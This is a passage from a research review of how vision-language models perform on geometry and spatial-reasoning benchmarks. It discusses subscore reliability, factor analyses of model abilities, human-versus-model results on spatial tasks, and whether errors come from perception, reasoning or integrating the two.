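Log-odds also exaggerate noise near the ceiling. On a 100-item test, going from 98 to 99 right answers adds 0.70 to the log-odds, more than the gap between algebra and geometry for either Gemini model. Harder questions help more than a change of scale. In *DatBench*, Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 small vision-language models on general image questions, and scores fell between 65% and 80%. After the researchers removed faulty questions and those that models could answer without the image, and favoured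 questions that separated strong models from weak ones, scores ranged from 10% to 65%.

### Does the geometry score add anything to the total?

Even a reliable skill score may be redundant. If models rank in the same order in geometry as they do overall, with similar gaps between them, we can already infer how they compare in geometry from their overall scores. Educational testing has a standard check for this, which Haberman (2008) proposed in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*. A subscore is the score on one part of a test, and a test-taker's true subscore is the average they would get over many equivalent versions of that part. By Haberman's criterion, a subscore adds value only if it predicts the true subscore better than the total score does.

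Sinharay and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary candidate in the teachers' exam, which has 30 questions in each of four subjects. The candidate got 12 mathematics questions right, when the average was 19.4, and 75 questions right in total, when the average was 78.6. A prediction from the subscore starts at the average and moves towards the observed score in proportion to the subscore's reliability, which is the share of the variation between test-takers that isn't measurement error. The mathematics reliability is 0.85, so the prediction is

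19.4 + 0.85 × (12 − 19.4) = 13.1

The prediction from the total works the same way, with a constant of 0.31 calculated from the correlations and reliabilities:

19.4 + 0.31 × (75 − 78.6) = 18.3

Haberman measures how much the subscore and the total score each reduce the average squared error in predicting candidates' ability in a subject, compared with predicting the average for everyone. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and the subscore's value equals its reliability. In mathematics, the subscore is the better predictor, at 0.85 versus 0.76 for the total. In science, a candidate's total score predicts their science ability better than their science score does, at 0.79 versus 0.72. The total is also the better predictor in reading and social studies.

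Most subscores in human tests fail the check. *Calculating the number of marks needed in a subtest* reports that only 16 of 94 subtests, from 25 tests, added value. According to Sinharay and colleagues, a subscore generally needs about 20 items and a correlation below about 0.85 with the other subscores, after correction for measurement error. Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, combine the two requirements:

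value ratio = 1.15 + 0.51 × reliability − 0.67 × corrected correlation with the rest of the test

A subscore is worth reporting if the ratio is above 1. With a reliability of 0.80, this requires a corrected correlation below about 0.83.

The same check can be roughly applied to the 11 models in MathBookEval. Take fundamental skills. The variance of the models' scores is 88.8 (in squared percentage points), and the standard error formula implies that about 34.3 of it is measurement error. The reliability is therefore 54.5 / 88.8, or 0.61. For the overall score, the value is the squared covariance between the true subscore and the true total, divided by the product of the true subscore's variance and the observed total's variance:

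72.1² / (54.5 × 103.1) = 0.93

| Domain | Prediction from domain score | Prediction from overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental skills | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Probability and statistics | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Geometry | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Algebra | 0.94 | 0.99 |

By this estimate, a model's geometry score is as good a guide to its true level in geometry as its overall score, and the other three domain scores add nothing to the overall score. A model's overall score is a better guide to its true level in fundamental skills than its 68 answers on those skills.

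These figures are very approximate. The standard error formula assumes that all items in a domain are equally hard, which overstates the measurement error and could easily reverse the geometry result. Eleven models are also far too few for precise estimates. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) points out that Haberman's method ignores the uncertainty from a limited sample of test-takers. Sinharay (2019), in *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing*, proposes significance tests to address this.

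A subscore that fails Haberman's criterion can still reveal a real gap. The criterion is about differences between test-takers, and both predictions start from the average subscore. If every model were exactly 20 points worse in geometry than in algebra, the gap would be real and important, but we could work out a model's geometry score from its total. Someone choosing between models could then ignore the breakdown, but a developer trying to improve all of them would still need it.

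### Is spatial ability separate from general ability?

Researchers can look for separate abilities by checking which benchmark scores rise and fall together across models. Factor analysis and principal component analysis summarise these patterns with a few underlying dimensions. If one dimension accounts for nearly all the differences between models, their patterns of strengths and weaknesses can differ only slightly.

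For text benchmarks, the share of variation that the first dimension explains depends heavily on the data. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) finds 79% on a set of frontier models. For AI agents, *Messier* (2026) finds 55% when it combines benchmarks into five broad groups, but only 25% to 34% when it analyses the benchmarks separately. Averaging benchmarks hides many of the differences a skill breakdown is supposed to reveal.

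Tiong, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Are We Measuring When We Evaluate Large Vision-Language Models?*, found a spatial factor. They trained four vision-language models on each of 23 tasks separately and measured how the training affected performance on 29 test tasks. After removing a dominant general factor, they found six more. The spatial one linked CLEVR, which has questions about computer-generated 3D objects, with VSR, which tests spatial relations in photographs.

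But the task most strongly tied to this "spatial" factor was OLIVE, a varied collection of simulated user requests, so the label may oversimplify what the factor measures. Two other factors mainly reflected whether questions were multiple-choice. The factors also transferred unevenly between models. When the researchers derived them from three models and applied them to the fourth, the error was 14 to 16 for two of the held-out models but 63 and 86 for the other two.

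A larger and more recent analysis, *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026), suggests that models have several narrow spatial skills instead of one broad one. It used the scores of 51 models on 12 benchmarks of spatial and physical reasoning. One dimension explained 55% of the variation and correlated at 0.95 with performance on nine general benchmarks, so the models that did well on spatial benchmarks were mostly the ones that did well on general benchmarks.

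The researchers then removed the part of each spatial score that general performance could predict. The average correlation between the remaining parts fell from 0.49 to 0.25, and the number of benchmark pairs with a correlation above 0.5 fell from 34 to 6. If the benchmarks shared a single spatial ability, the remaining parts should still have been correlated. Only three pairs stayed almost as closely correlated as before, and in one of them both benchmarks test pointing to a place in an image. VSI-Bench, which tests spatial reasoning from video, and BLINK, which tests visual perception across several images, had a correlation of −0.36.

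Joshi and colleagues found a correlation of −0.19 between mathematics and spatial reasoning among 26 models, and suggest that training for reasoning may harm perception. But with so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.54 to 0.21, so there may be no trade-off. All the models had between 1 and 10 billion parameters, and models of similar size differ less in general ability, which tends to lower correlations between skills. None of these analyses has a separate score for school geometry, so we can't tell from them whether it is a separate ability.

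Models also differ from the human test-takers for whom psychologists developed these methods. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) notes that companies may release only models that do well on internal tests, and that the population of models changes quickly. Larger models also tend to be better at most things, so a "general ability" factor may largely measure the number of parameters. When Kearns added size to a statistical model of benchmark scores, the dominant factor disappeared and predictions for unseen benchmarks improved.

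Many models are also closely related. One study that Kearns reviews started with 3,862 models and kept only 591, mostly to remove near-duplicates. Of the 51 models in Navasardyan and Davtyan's data, nine are different sizes of InternVL3.5, and at least 13 are adapted from another named model. Related models share training data and often an image encoder, so they tend to have similar strengths and weaknesses. The 51 models therefore provide less evidence than 51 unrelated ones would, and error margins that treat them as independent are too narrow.

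## How do models do on spatial tasks outside school mathematics?

Strong vision-language models do as well as people at saying where things are in a simple picture, such as which of two objects on a table is on the left. They do much worse than people when they have to imagine the table from the side, or work out what an object looks like after someone folds or turns it. In photographs of cluttered scenes, they struggle even with questions about position.

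### The main kinds of spatial task

Some spatial questions are about the scene as the picture shows it. Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues (2026) test relative position in *SPINBENCH* by asking whether a mustard bottle is to the left or right of a Rubik's cube. Other questions are about depth, such as whether a marker or a foam brick is farther from the camera, or about occlusion, where one object hides part of another.

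Other questions require imagining a change. In perspective-taking, the viewer moves. The model gets a photo of a table from the front and has to pick the photo that shows it from the left. For mental rotation, the model might have to choose the picture that shows a car after it has turned 135 degrees clockwise. Folding and assembly tasks change the object itself. *Spatial-DISE* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a classic test in which someone folds a sheet of paper, punches a hole in it and unfolds it, and the model has to choose the resulting pattern of holes.

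Navigation and tracking tasks usually involve several pictures or a video. A navigation question might be about the route through a building that the model has seen on video. *SITE*, by Wang, Tan and colleagues, tests tracking across views by giving the model a picture from a camera worn by a person and having it find the matching picture from a camera standing nearby.

### Seeing a scene from somewhere else

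Zhang and colleagues' SpinBench benchmark has 2,739 items in seven groups. GPT-5 scored highest of the 43 models, with 78.5%, and people scored 91.2%. The scores below are corrected for guessing, so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

| Task | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right, in one picture | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| In front or behind, in one picture | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Whether an object moved left or right between two pictures | 0.92 | 0.92 |
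| Which object would be nearer from behind | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Which object would be on the left or right from the side | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| Pick the photo of a scene from a new viewpoint | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Whether a household object turned clockwise | 0.12 | 0.93 |
| Mental rotation, cars | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Mental rotation, GPT-5's weakest set | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| Pick the side view of a face, by the viewer's left and right | −0.44 | 0.56 |

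GPT-5 did about as well as people when the answer was visible in the picture. It could also work out the view from behind, where the nearer object becomes the farther one. It did much worse on the view from the side, where near and far become left and right. Some rows in the table are based on few items (the car scores are consistent with a set of only 20), so small differences mean little.

A score below zero means a model is systematically wrong. In one task, two pictures show a person's face before and after a turn. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.94 on which way the person turned from the viewer's perspective, but −0.66 on which way they turned from their own perspective. With two options, a score of −0.66 means about 17% of answers were right, so the model mostly gave the viewer's answer to both questions. GPT-5 scored 0.63 and 0.55. People scored 0.25 and 0.61, so they often mixed up the two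 perspectives too.

Older results show the same weakness. *OmniSpatial* (2025) has 1,533 questions in 50 subcategories. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 56.3%, more than 30 points below the human score. It scored 77.1% on questions from the camera's viewpoint and 48.4% on questions from another person's or object's viewpoint.

SITE, which also corrects its scores for guessing, has 8,068 items from 30 older datasets and one new one. On a sample of 300 items, people scored 67.5% and GPT-4o 35.6%. The gap was widest on items that combine several views, where people scored 87.5% and GPT-4o 17.8%. Wang and colleagues found that people made no mistakes on a sample of the camera-matching items, while GPT-4o scored 29% in one direction and 38% in the other. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the size of these gaps is out of date.

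### Cluttered photographs

SpinBench's position questions mostly show a few objects on a table. *SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) uses photographs with an average of 21 objects, 12 of them partly hidden. It has 1,400 items in six categories and 30 subcategories, and every item has a multiple-choice and an open-ended version. InternVL3.5-72B had the best multiple-choice score and GPT-5-mini the best open-ended score.

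| Category | InternVL3.5-72B, choice | GPT-5-mini, choice | People, choice | GPT-5-mini, open | People, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative position | 66.0 | 62.7 | 91.5 | 49.5 | 69.8 |
| Depth and occlusion | 57.1 | 54.8 | 74.1 | 34.7 | 50.2 |
| Navigation | 54.9 | 56.5 | 87.8 | 37.1 | 62.9 |
| Orientation | 53.5 | 60.4 | 91.6 | 37.1 | 70.3 |
| 3D geometry | 50.0 | 48.7 | 93.7 | 45.4 | 73.5 |
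| Size and scale | 49.2 | 44.8 | 88.9 | 42.5 | 65.5 |
| Overall | 54.9 | 54.3 | 87.6 | 40.9 | 64.9 |

Both models do best on relative position, but they still score at least 25 points below people. So the near-perfect SpinBench scores apply to simple scenes, not to relative position in general.

InternVL scores lowest on size and scale, but it is furthest behind people in 3D geometry, by 44 points. It comes closest to people in depth and occlusion, which people also find hard. No model in Wasi and colleagues' results scores above 51.3% on 3D geometry, although they describe it as one of the areas where strong models excel.

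The answer format also changes which category looks weakest. GPT-5-mini scores lowest on size and scale when questions are multiple choice, and on depth and occlusion when they are open-ended. Without answer options, its orientation score falls by 23 points, while its size score falls by only 2. After the usual correction for guessing, its multiple-choice score for size would be about 26%, well below its open-ended score of 42.5%, probably because the wrong options on size questions were misleading.

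A model can answer some spatial questions partly from general knowledge. When GPT-4 Turbo was given only the text of the questions in *OmniSpatial*, it scored 41% on traffic and 43% on handling objects, compared with about 25% for random guessing. High scores in those categories, such as o3's 72% on handling objects, therefore overstate how well a model interprets the scene. On geometric reasoning, which involves mentally transforming shapes, GPT-4 Turbo scored 26% without the pictures, and o3 scored 30% with them.

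### Turning, folding and assembling objects

Spatial-DISE classifies its 559 items in two ways. An item is static if nothing moves and dynamic if the solver has to imagine a change. Each item also concerns either the parts of a single object or how an object relates to other objects or to a viewer. Huang and colleagues compared 32 models with 54 people. The best model was ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-thinking.

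| Type of item | Typical task | Doubao | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object, static | Find a shape hidden in a figure | 35.6 | 26.4 | 76.8 |
| One object, dynamic | Rotate or fold a shape | 40.9 | 33.6 | 80.2 |
| Relations, static | Choose the view from a given side | 31.4 | 25.7 | 81.1 |
| Relations, dynamic | Fit pieces together | 61.9 | 23.8 | 61.1 |
| All items | | 42.0 | 30.1 | 76.8 |

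Guessing gets about 25%, so GPT-5 did little better than chance except on rotating and folding. Doubao matched people at fitting pieces together, and was clearly better at this than at the other tasks. Its lead of 0.8 points is too small to show that it is better than people, since the 95% interval for its score runs from 51% to 73%. Huang and colleagues observed that Doubao compared edges, angles and connection points, which is closer to calculating than to picturing the pieces.

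Dynamic items require a solver to understand a shape and then imagine it in motion. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 38.3% on these and 23.6% on static items, while o4-mini scored about 33% on dynamic items and 35% on static ones. The static and dynamic items are different tasks, so we can't tell from these scores whether movement itself makes a problem harder. The number of steps may matter more. Even Doubao scored only 30.8% on the paper-folding test, which requires a fold, a punch and an unfolding.

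GPT-5 scores higher on textbook exercises, but people find them easier too. MathSpatial, the benchmark in *Do MLLMs Really Understand Space?*, has 2,000 school problems with clean diagrams, such as completing a missing view of a solid. GPT-5 solved 58.5% of them and people solved 96.3%. The paper describes abstract deduction as the hardest of its three categories. Judging by item counts inferred from the published scores, that was true of GPT-4.1, which got about 10% in abstract deduction and 38% in recognition. GPT-5 scored almost the same in all three categories, with 57.7% in recognition, 60.4% in inferring missing information and 57.6% in abstract deduction.

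Much of the change comes from one type of problem, calculating geometric properties. GPT-5 solved 52% of these 482 problems, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o solved none. The much smaller Llama3-8B solved 9%, which suggests that the answer format or the scoring also held some models back. Of the 11 subtypes, GPT-5 scored lowest on a type of recognition problem, where it solved 14 of 49 and people solved them all.

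### The newest models

These benchmarks compare people only with models from 2025 or earlier, and developers have released several stronger models since. *PolyComp* tested 2026 models on assembly. A model sees two views of a solid made of cubes, each from a different side, and has to choose which of four pairs of pieces would form it. In the wrong options, one cube is out of place or one piece is a mirror image.

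GPT-5.6 Sol got 50.0% right, Claude Fable 5 39.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 27.5%, which is close to chance. The problems are deliberately hard, since GPT-5.5 had got 100 of the 120 wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol did worst on solids based on rectangular loops, which make up 65 of the problems. If the four families of shapes counted equally, its score would be about 62%. The study has no human score, though its author checked that the pictures contain enough information to solve every problem.

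The standard video test is VSI-Bench, which has more than 5,000 questions about indoor spaces. *SpatialMind* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores of 56.5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 52.2 for GPT-5.6 Luna, neither of which is its developer's strongest model. Both did best on object sizes (74.3 and 71.2). Gemini did worst on route planning (38.1) and Luna on estimating distances (26.2).

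Small specialised models do better. Zhao and colleagues built two, and the larger one averages 72.3 on VSI-Bench. It also scores 93.9% on MindCube, compared with 71.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. MindCube tests whether a model can work out the layout of a space from a few views of it. The larger model scores 92.5% on judging relative direction but only 46.9% on route planning.

So far, models have matched people mainly on basic relations in uncluttered scenes, simple movements and the view from behind. GPT-5 could already handle all of these. Doubao also matched people at fitting pieces together in Spatial-DISE, where people got only 61.1%. Newer models may have closed other gaps, but some assembly problems were still hard for a leading model in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4% on loop-shaped solids. The newest models are also not fully reliable on easy items. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example,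 had a strict score of 73.1% on the spatial items of Kelly and colleagues.

### Matched claims about the same scene

A model can get a spatial question right just because it tends to say yes or pick "left". Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using*, designed the SpaceConflict benchmark to expose such habits. Each test pair has one true and one false claim about the same pictures. The two claims differ in a single detail, such as which of two objects is behind the other. The model sees the claims separately and must label each one as supported, contradictory or unknown. The benchmark has 10,948 pairs, plus 2,500 claims that the pictures neither support nor contradict.

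The claims fall into four levels. First-level claims require one fact from the scene. Second-level claims require combining two facts, such as working out that A is left of C because A is left of B and B is left of C. Third-level claims require combining several views or moments of a video. At the fourth level, the text describes a change, and the claim is about the scene after that change. The table gives the percentage of single claims each model labelled correctly, then the percentage of pairs in which it labelled both claims correctly.

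| Model | One fact | Two facts | Several views | After a change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 61 / 49 | 92 / 87 | 64 / 46 | 65 / 40 | 65 / 52 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59 / 46 | 92 / 88 | 58 / 49 | 65 / 44 | 63 / 51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53 / 38 | 89 / 85 | 58 / 37 | 68 / 46 | 58 / 44 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56 / 42 | 51 / 41 | 62 / 37 | 62 / 45 | 57 / 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52 / 37 | 87 / 82 | 56 / 29 | 59 / 45 | 57 / 42 |
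| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43 / 22 | 74 / 58 | 45 / 13 | 57 / 35 | 48 / 27 |

The pair scores are lower than the single-claim scores, often by 15 points or more. A model that labels every claim "supported" gets half of the paired claims right but none of the pairs. The two scores aren't fully comparable, because only the single-claim score includes claims that the pictures can't settle. Still, we can infer from them that GPT-5.4 got exactly one claim right in somewhere between 20% and 40% of the single-fact pairs, which earns it credit in the single-claim score but not in the pair score.

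The levels don't get steadily harder. Most of these models score far higher on questions that need two facts than on questions that need one. Combining facts can't be easier than reading them, so the facts in the second level must be easier to read than those in the first. The levels therefore differ in content as well as in the reasoning they need, possibly because Zhang and Lu drew the items from several existing datasets.

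The models also have different strengths. GPT-5.4 is 38 points better than Gemma-4-31B at combining two facts, but slightly worse on single facts. Qwen3.6-27B has the best overall scores, while GPT-5.4 does best on scenes after a change. A newer model can also do worse than its predecessor, as Qwen3.8-27B gets 63% on claims with two facts, down from 92% for Qwen3.6-27B.

Zhang and Lu obtained all these scores with replies limited to 512 tokens and extended reasoning turned off where they could. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scored 29% overall, compared with 51% for the version without built-in reasoning, probably because the limit cut off many of the Thinking model's longer replies. The other models might also do better if they could reason at greater length.

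Zhang and Lu also tested whether models can use a fact they can report. For 160 sequences about numbers of objects, they asked for the starting number in one request and the number after two described changes in another. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 gave the right starting number in 65% of cases and the right final number in 27.5%. The scores were 62.5% and 35% for the 9-billion model, and 60% and 59% for the 27-billion model. The largest model was no better than the smallest at reading the scene, but it was about twice as good at using what it had read.

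Larger models didn't have the same advantage on 47 scenes where the models had to give the relation between two objects after a change of coordinates. The largest model identified the original relation correctly in 41 scenes but got the final relation right in only 4, while the smallest got it right in 12. When the researchers supplied the original relation in words, the largest model gave the correct final relation in all 47.

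### Why benchmarks disagree about the weakest skill

The six benchmarks with human scores each give a different weakest category for their best model:

| Benchmark | Items | Best model | People | Best model's lowest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpinBench | 2,739 | GPT-5, 78.5% | 91.2% | Side views of faces |
| SpatiaLab (multiple choice) | 1,400 | InternVL3.5-72B, 54.9% | 87.6% | Size and scale |
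| *OmniSpatial* | 1,533 | o3, 56.3% | Over 30 points higher | Geometric reasoning |
| Spatial-DISE | 559 | Doubao-1.5-thinking, 42.0% | 76.8% | View from a given side |
| SITE (corrected for guessing) | 8,068 | GPT-4o, 37.8% | 67.5% on a sample | Movement and navigation |
| MathSpatial | 2,000 | GPT-5, 58.5% | 96.3% | Abstract deduction, by 0.1 points |

The benchmarks' results differ partly because they define skills differently. "3D geometry" in SpatiaLab is about objects in photographs, while "geometric reasoning" in OmniSpatial is closer to the puzzles in an aptitude test. SITE's 3D information category mixes judging depth, folding cubes and calculating how a camera moved, and people score only 54.7% on it. SITE's navigation items include long videos, on which people also do badly (52.5%), whereas SpatiaLab's navigation questions are about routes in photographs.

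The benchmarks agree better if we group the items by what the solver has to do. Models find it hard to change viewpoint wherever a benchmark tests this separately, as in SpinBench (new views of a scene), OmniSpatial (questions from another viewpoint), SITE (multi-view items) and Spatial-DISE (views from a given side). In SpatiaLab, only 17% of the questions require mental rotation, so a weakness in that skill would hardly affect the category scores.

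Models also differ within a single benchmark, where the definitions are the same for all of them. In SITE, GPT-4o is weakest at movement, but seven of the nine models are weakest at combining views. On the same assembly items in Spatial-DISE, Doubao gets 62% and GPT-5 gets 24%. If spatial reasoning were a single skill, models might be better or worse at it overall, but they wouldn't differ this much in which tasks they do worst on.

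Training results also suggest that spatial reasoning consists of several skills. When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one of their four types of item at a time, it improved mainly on that type. Its scores on the other types rose little, and some fell. Models that do well on one spatial benchmark tend to do well on others, but mostly, as noted earlier, because of their general ability. A high average on spatial tasks is weak evidence that a model can plan a robot's route, since the specialised model with 92.5% on direction still gets more than half of the route questions wrong.

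## Do models fail at seeing the figure, at reasoning, or at joining the two?

Models fail at all three, but how much each failure matters varies by model. In controlled tests on textbook geometry, a typical small model from early 2025 gets most problems wrong even when it receives the facts as text, so better vision alone would not help it much. Some of the strongest models of that year solve roughly 75% to 85% of the text versions, but score 10 to 20 points lower when the same facts are shown in a diagram.

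To find out which step fails, researchers keep the problem fixed and change only how its information reaches the model, because final answers alone can't show this. Comparing problems with figures to different problems without them, as in M3Kang, can't show it either.

### One problem in several versions

In an early experiment of this kind, *GeoEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested two models on 300 geometry questions, with and without a written description of the diagram. WizardMath-7B, a text-only model, rose from 38.1% to 56.8% with the description, as expected, since it had no other access to the diagram. GPT-4V rose from 40.3% to 45.6%. That suggests it had been missing something in the diagrams, but the gain is only 16 questions out of 300 and could be chance. With descriptions, WizardMath-7B scored higher than GPT-4V even though it couldn't process images, so mathematical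 skill (or earlier exposure to some of the questions in training) mattered at least as much as vision.

MathLens is a much more controlled test, with 926 textbook-style problems. In *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning*, Chung, Joshi and colleagues (2025) built it from a collection that lists each problem's facts in symbolic form. One problem's list includes a triangle BDF and an angle DFB of 65 degrees.

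To draw the diagram, a program turns each fact into a condition on the coordinates of the points, then searches for coordinates that satisfy all the conditions. If AB is perpendicular to BC, for example, the condition is that the dot product of the vectors from B to A and B to C (the product of their horizontal parts plus the product of their vertical parts) must be zero. Some diagrams show an obtuse angle as acute, like competition figures marked "not drawn to scale", so that a solver can't estimate the answer by eye.

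Fixed templates turn the same list into a text description, which states that BDF is a triangle, that angle DFB is 65 degrees, and so on. The question asks for an unknown quantity and leaves out every fact that the diagram or description supplies, so a solver needs one or the other. Finally, each fact becomes a perception probe, a simple question that tests only whether the model has read that fact off the figure. For the 65-degree angle, the model must pick which of two named angles has that size. Each problem has about seven probes, which together cover every fact that the formal solution uses.

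Each problem comes with eight diagrams. One is the original, one is a plain redrawing, and the other six add lines, add shapes, mirror the diagram, rotate it, rename its points or merge it with another problem's diagram. Two of the researchers screened everything by hand and kept only problems they could solve themselves. They rejected 44% of the candidates, mostly because of faulty or unclear diagrams.

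Chung and colleagues then sort a model's wrong answers on the diagram version by how it did on the other two tests:

| All probes right? | Text version right? | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Perception and reasoning |
| No | Yes | Perception |
| Yes | No | Reasoning |
| Yes | Yes | Integration failure |

An integration failure is a wrong answer to a problem when the model reads the figure correctly and can solve the text version. Chung and colleagues call these errors "multimodal-specific". They infer that the model failed to combine the figure with its reasoning because the other two explanations, misreading the figure and reasoning badly, seem to be ruled out. They don't observe this failure directly.

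### Text against diagrams

Chung and colleagues tested 13 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and six larger ones. For some of these models, the table gives the percentage of problems each solved from the text description and from the redrawn diagram.

| Model | Text | Diagram | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.9 | 33.2 | 5.7 |
| Open-Vision-Reasoner-7B | 70.4 | 43.7 | 26.7 |
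| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 69.2 | 59.9 | 9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 52.9 | 41.0 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 39.1 | 10.0 |
| OpenAI o3 | 74.5 | 61.4 | 13.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | 82.3 | 72.7 | 9.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) | 84.1 | 64.4 | 19.7 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B fails 67% of the problems when the facts are in a diagram and 61% when they are in text, so putting the facts into words removes fewer than one in ten of its failures. It removes about a third for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and more than half for Claude 4 Sonnet. As models get better at reasoning, the diagram accounts for a larger share of their remaining failures. The gap between text and diagram scores can also widen as a model improves. Open-Vision-Reasoner-7B, a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gained 31.5 points on text but only 10.5 on diagrams.

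The probes test how well the models read single facts, with two options per question, so guessing would score 50%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 87% on the lengths marked in a diagram, but only 49% on which lines are parallel and 50% on which angles are equal. OpenAI's o3 scored between 93% and 100% on every type of fact. But even small error rates add up over a whole problem. A model that reads each fact correctly 95% of the time, independently, would read all seven facts correctly in only 70% of problems (0.95⁷).

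Irrelevant material in the diagram lowers scores more than an unfamiliar orientation does. Adding random lines lowered o3's score from 61.4% to 51.9%, and adding random shapes lowered it to 49.9%. Mirroring or rotating the diagram made almost no difference.

### What further training improves

Most of the small models in the study are versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that different teams trained further, so Chung and colleagues could compare training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems itself and is rewarded for correct answers.

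Supervised training on text alone mostly improved scores on the text versions of the problems. Revisual-R1's score rose from 38.9% to 62.3% on the text versions and from 33.2% to 39.2% on the diagrams. Reinforcement learning, which included problems with images, then added 1.5 points on text and 6.6 on diagrams. Chung and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning after strong text training mainly improves perception. The evidence from Open-Vision-Reasoner, the other model trained this way, is less clear because reinforcement learning added 4.2 points on text and 5.0 on diagrams. The probes give the conclusion more support, because the models trained with reinforcement learning generally became better at reading the figures.

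Reinforcement learning also made the small models more consistent. Chung and colleagues measured how often a model gives the same answer to two versions of a problem's diagram, and this rate rose by 4.5 to 23 points in all seven families of small models. Some of the increase follows from higher accuracy, since two right answers always agree.

After supervised training on problems with images, the model Vision-R1 scored 34.3% on the original diagrams, almost the same as before, but its score on the redrawn ones fell from 33.2% to 26.8%. Testing on the original diagrams alone would have missed this harm. The training probably made the model rely more on how diagrams look in published problems.

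Surprisingly, supervised training on text alone improved some kinds of visual perception. It raised Open-Vision-Reasoner's score on parallel lines from 49% to 80% and on the sizes of angles from 68% to 86%, but left its score on equal lengths at 57%. Chung and colleagues suggest that models learn to recheck their initial reading of an image. They found "Wait" or "But wait" more often in answers that training had turned from wrong to right than in answers that were right both before and after training.

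That evidence is suggestive at best. The questions a model used to get wrong are probably the harder ones, and its answers may show more hesitation on hard questions whether or not hesitation helps. Some of the improvement may also come from better guessing. In one published example, the model correctly identifies three points that lie on a line, partly by reasoning that this arrangement is typical of problems with a circle and an outside point.

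All these comparisons are between public models, which differ in training data and settings as well as method, so Chung and colleagues don't attribute the differences to method alone. The main results cover only geometry. On a smaller set of 107 problems from other fields, most of the changes again involved perception, but they were less stable.

### Are integration failures real?

Chung and colleagues find that as training reduces perception and reasoning errors, integration failures make up a growing share of the remaining errors. This follows partly from the definition, because a problem can count as an integration failure only if the model passes both the separate perception and reasoning tests, and a better model passes both more often.

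The category probably also includes some perception errors, because a model can pass a two-option probe by guessing. Suppose a model reads 80% of the facts correctly and guesses the rest. It then gets 90% of the probes right and passes all seven on 48% of problems (0.9⁷), but it reads all seven facts on only 21% (0.8⁷). It therefore guesses at least one fact on more than half of the problems where it passes every probe. Chung and colleagues tried four options in preliminary tests, but weaker models then tended to favour certain answer positions.

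A probe is also easier than the reading that the full problem requires, because it names the points to look at. To solve the full problem, a model must first find the relevant part of the diagram. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that some of the failures they count as integration failures may be failures to locate things in the figure.

Inconsistent answers can also be mistaken for integration failures. OpenAI's o3 gives the same answer to two versions of a diagram only 59% of the time. A model that has no trouble combining vision and reasoning, but gets any version of a problem right 80% of the time at random, would solve the text version and fail the diagram version of 16% of problems (0.8 × 0.2). These would all look like integration failures if the model passed the probes. One way to check for this would be to count the opposite cases, where a model solves the diagram version and fails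 the text version. If integration were a real difficulty, these should be clearly less common than cases where the model solves only the text version, among problems whose facts it reads correctly.

Other experiments suggest that models do have trouble combining seeing with reasoning. In the SpaceConflict scenes with a change of coordinates, the largest Qwen3.5 model could usually identify the original relation in the image and could always reason from it when it was given in words, but it rarely did both together.

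Models also lose accuracy when the picture contains only the words of the problem and no diagram. In *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026), models received mathematics problems either as text or as a picture of that text, in black letters on white. The pictures lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, and a gap remained in newer models such as Gemini 3.6 Flash. *VisTIRA* (2026) reports a similar loss for GPT-5, from 79.9% to 73.9% on 5,000 problems. For two small Qwen3-VL models, the loss was only 1 to 2 points, which could be chance on 814 problems. Misread symbols may explain some of these losses. Still, part of the penalty for diagrams in MathLens may come from receiving information as an image rather than from geometry.

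### Problems that are easier as pictures

In *MIRROR*, Ye, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared text and image versions of the problems in ODA-Data, a new geometry set. They started with problems in words, had Gemini 3 Pro draw a diagram for each, and removed from the wording whatever the diagram showed. Qwen3-VL-4B solved 29.6% of the resulting training problems from text and 10.5% from images.

This large apparent penalty for images comes from problems that the researchers selected for large differences between the text and image versions. The model attempted each version 32 times, and a problem stayed in the set only if the model almost always failed exactly one version. On an unfiltered random sample, the same model solved 35.9% from text and 35.4% from images. So the selected problems show that large differences occur, but not that they are typical.

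Although the averages are equal, individual problems can be easier for the model in one version than in the other. On 38% of the selected problems, the model had a higher success rate with the image alone than with the text alone or with both together. One such problem gives four points, A, B, C and D, and asks for the smallest possible total distance from them to a fifth point. With the diagram, the model identified the best point as the intersection of AC and BD, which gives the exact answer, 3√2 + 2√5. With only the coordinates, it searched through possible positions and roughly estimated the distance as 8.74.

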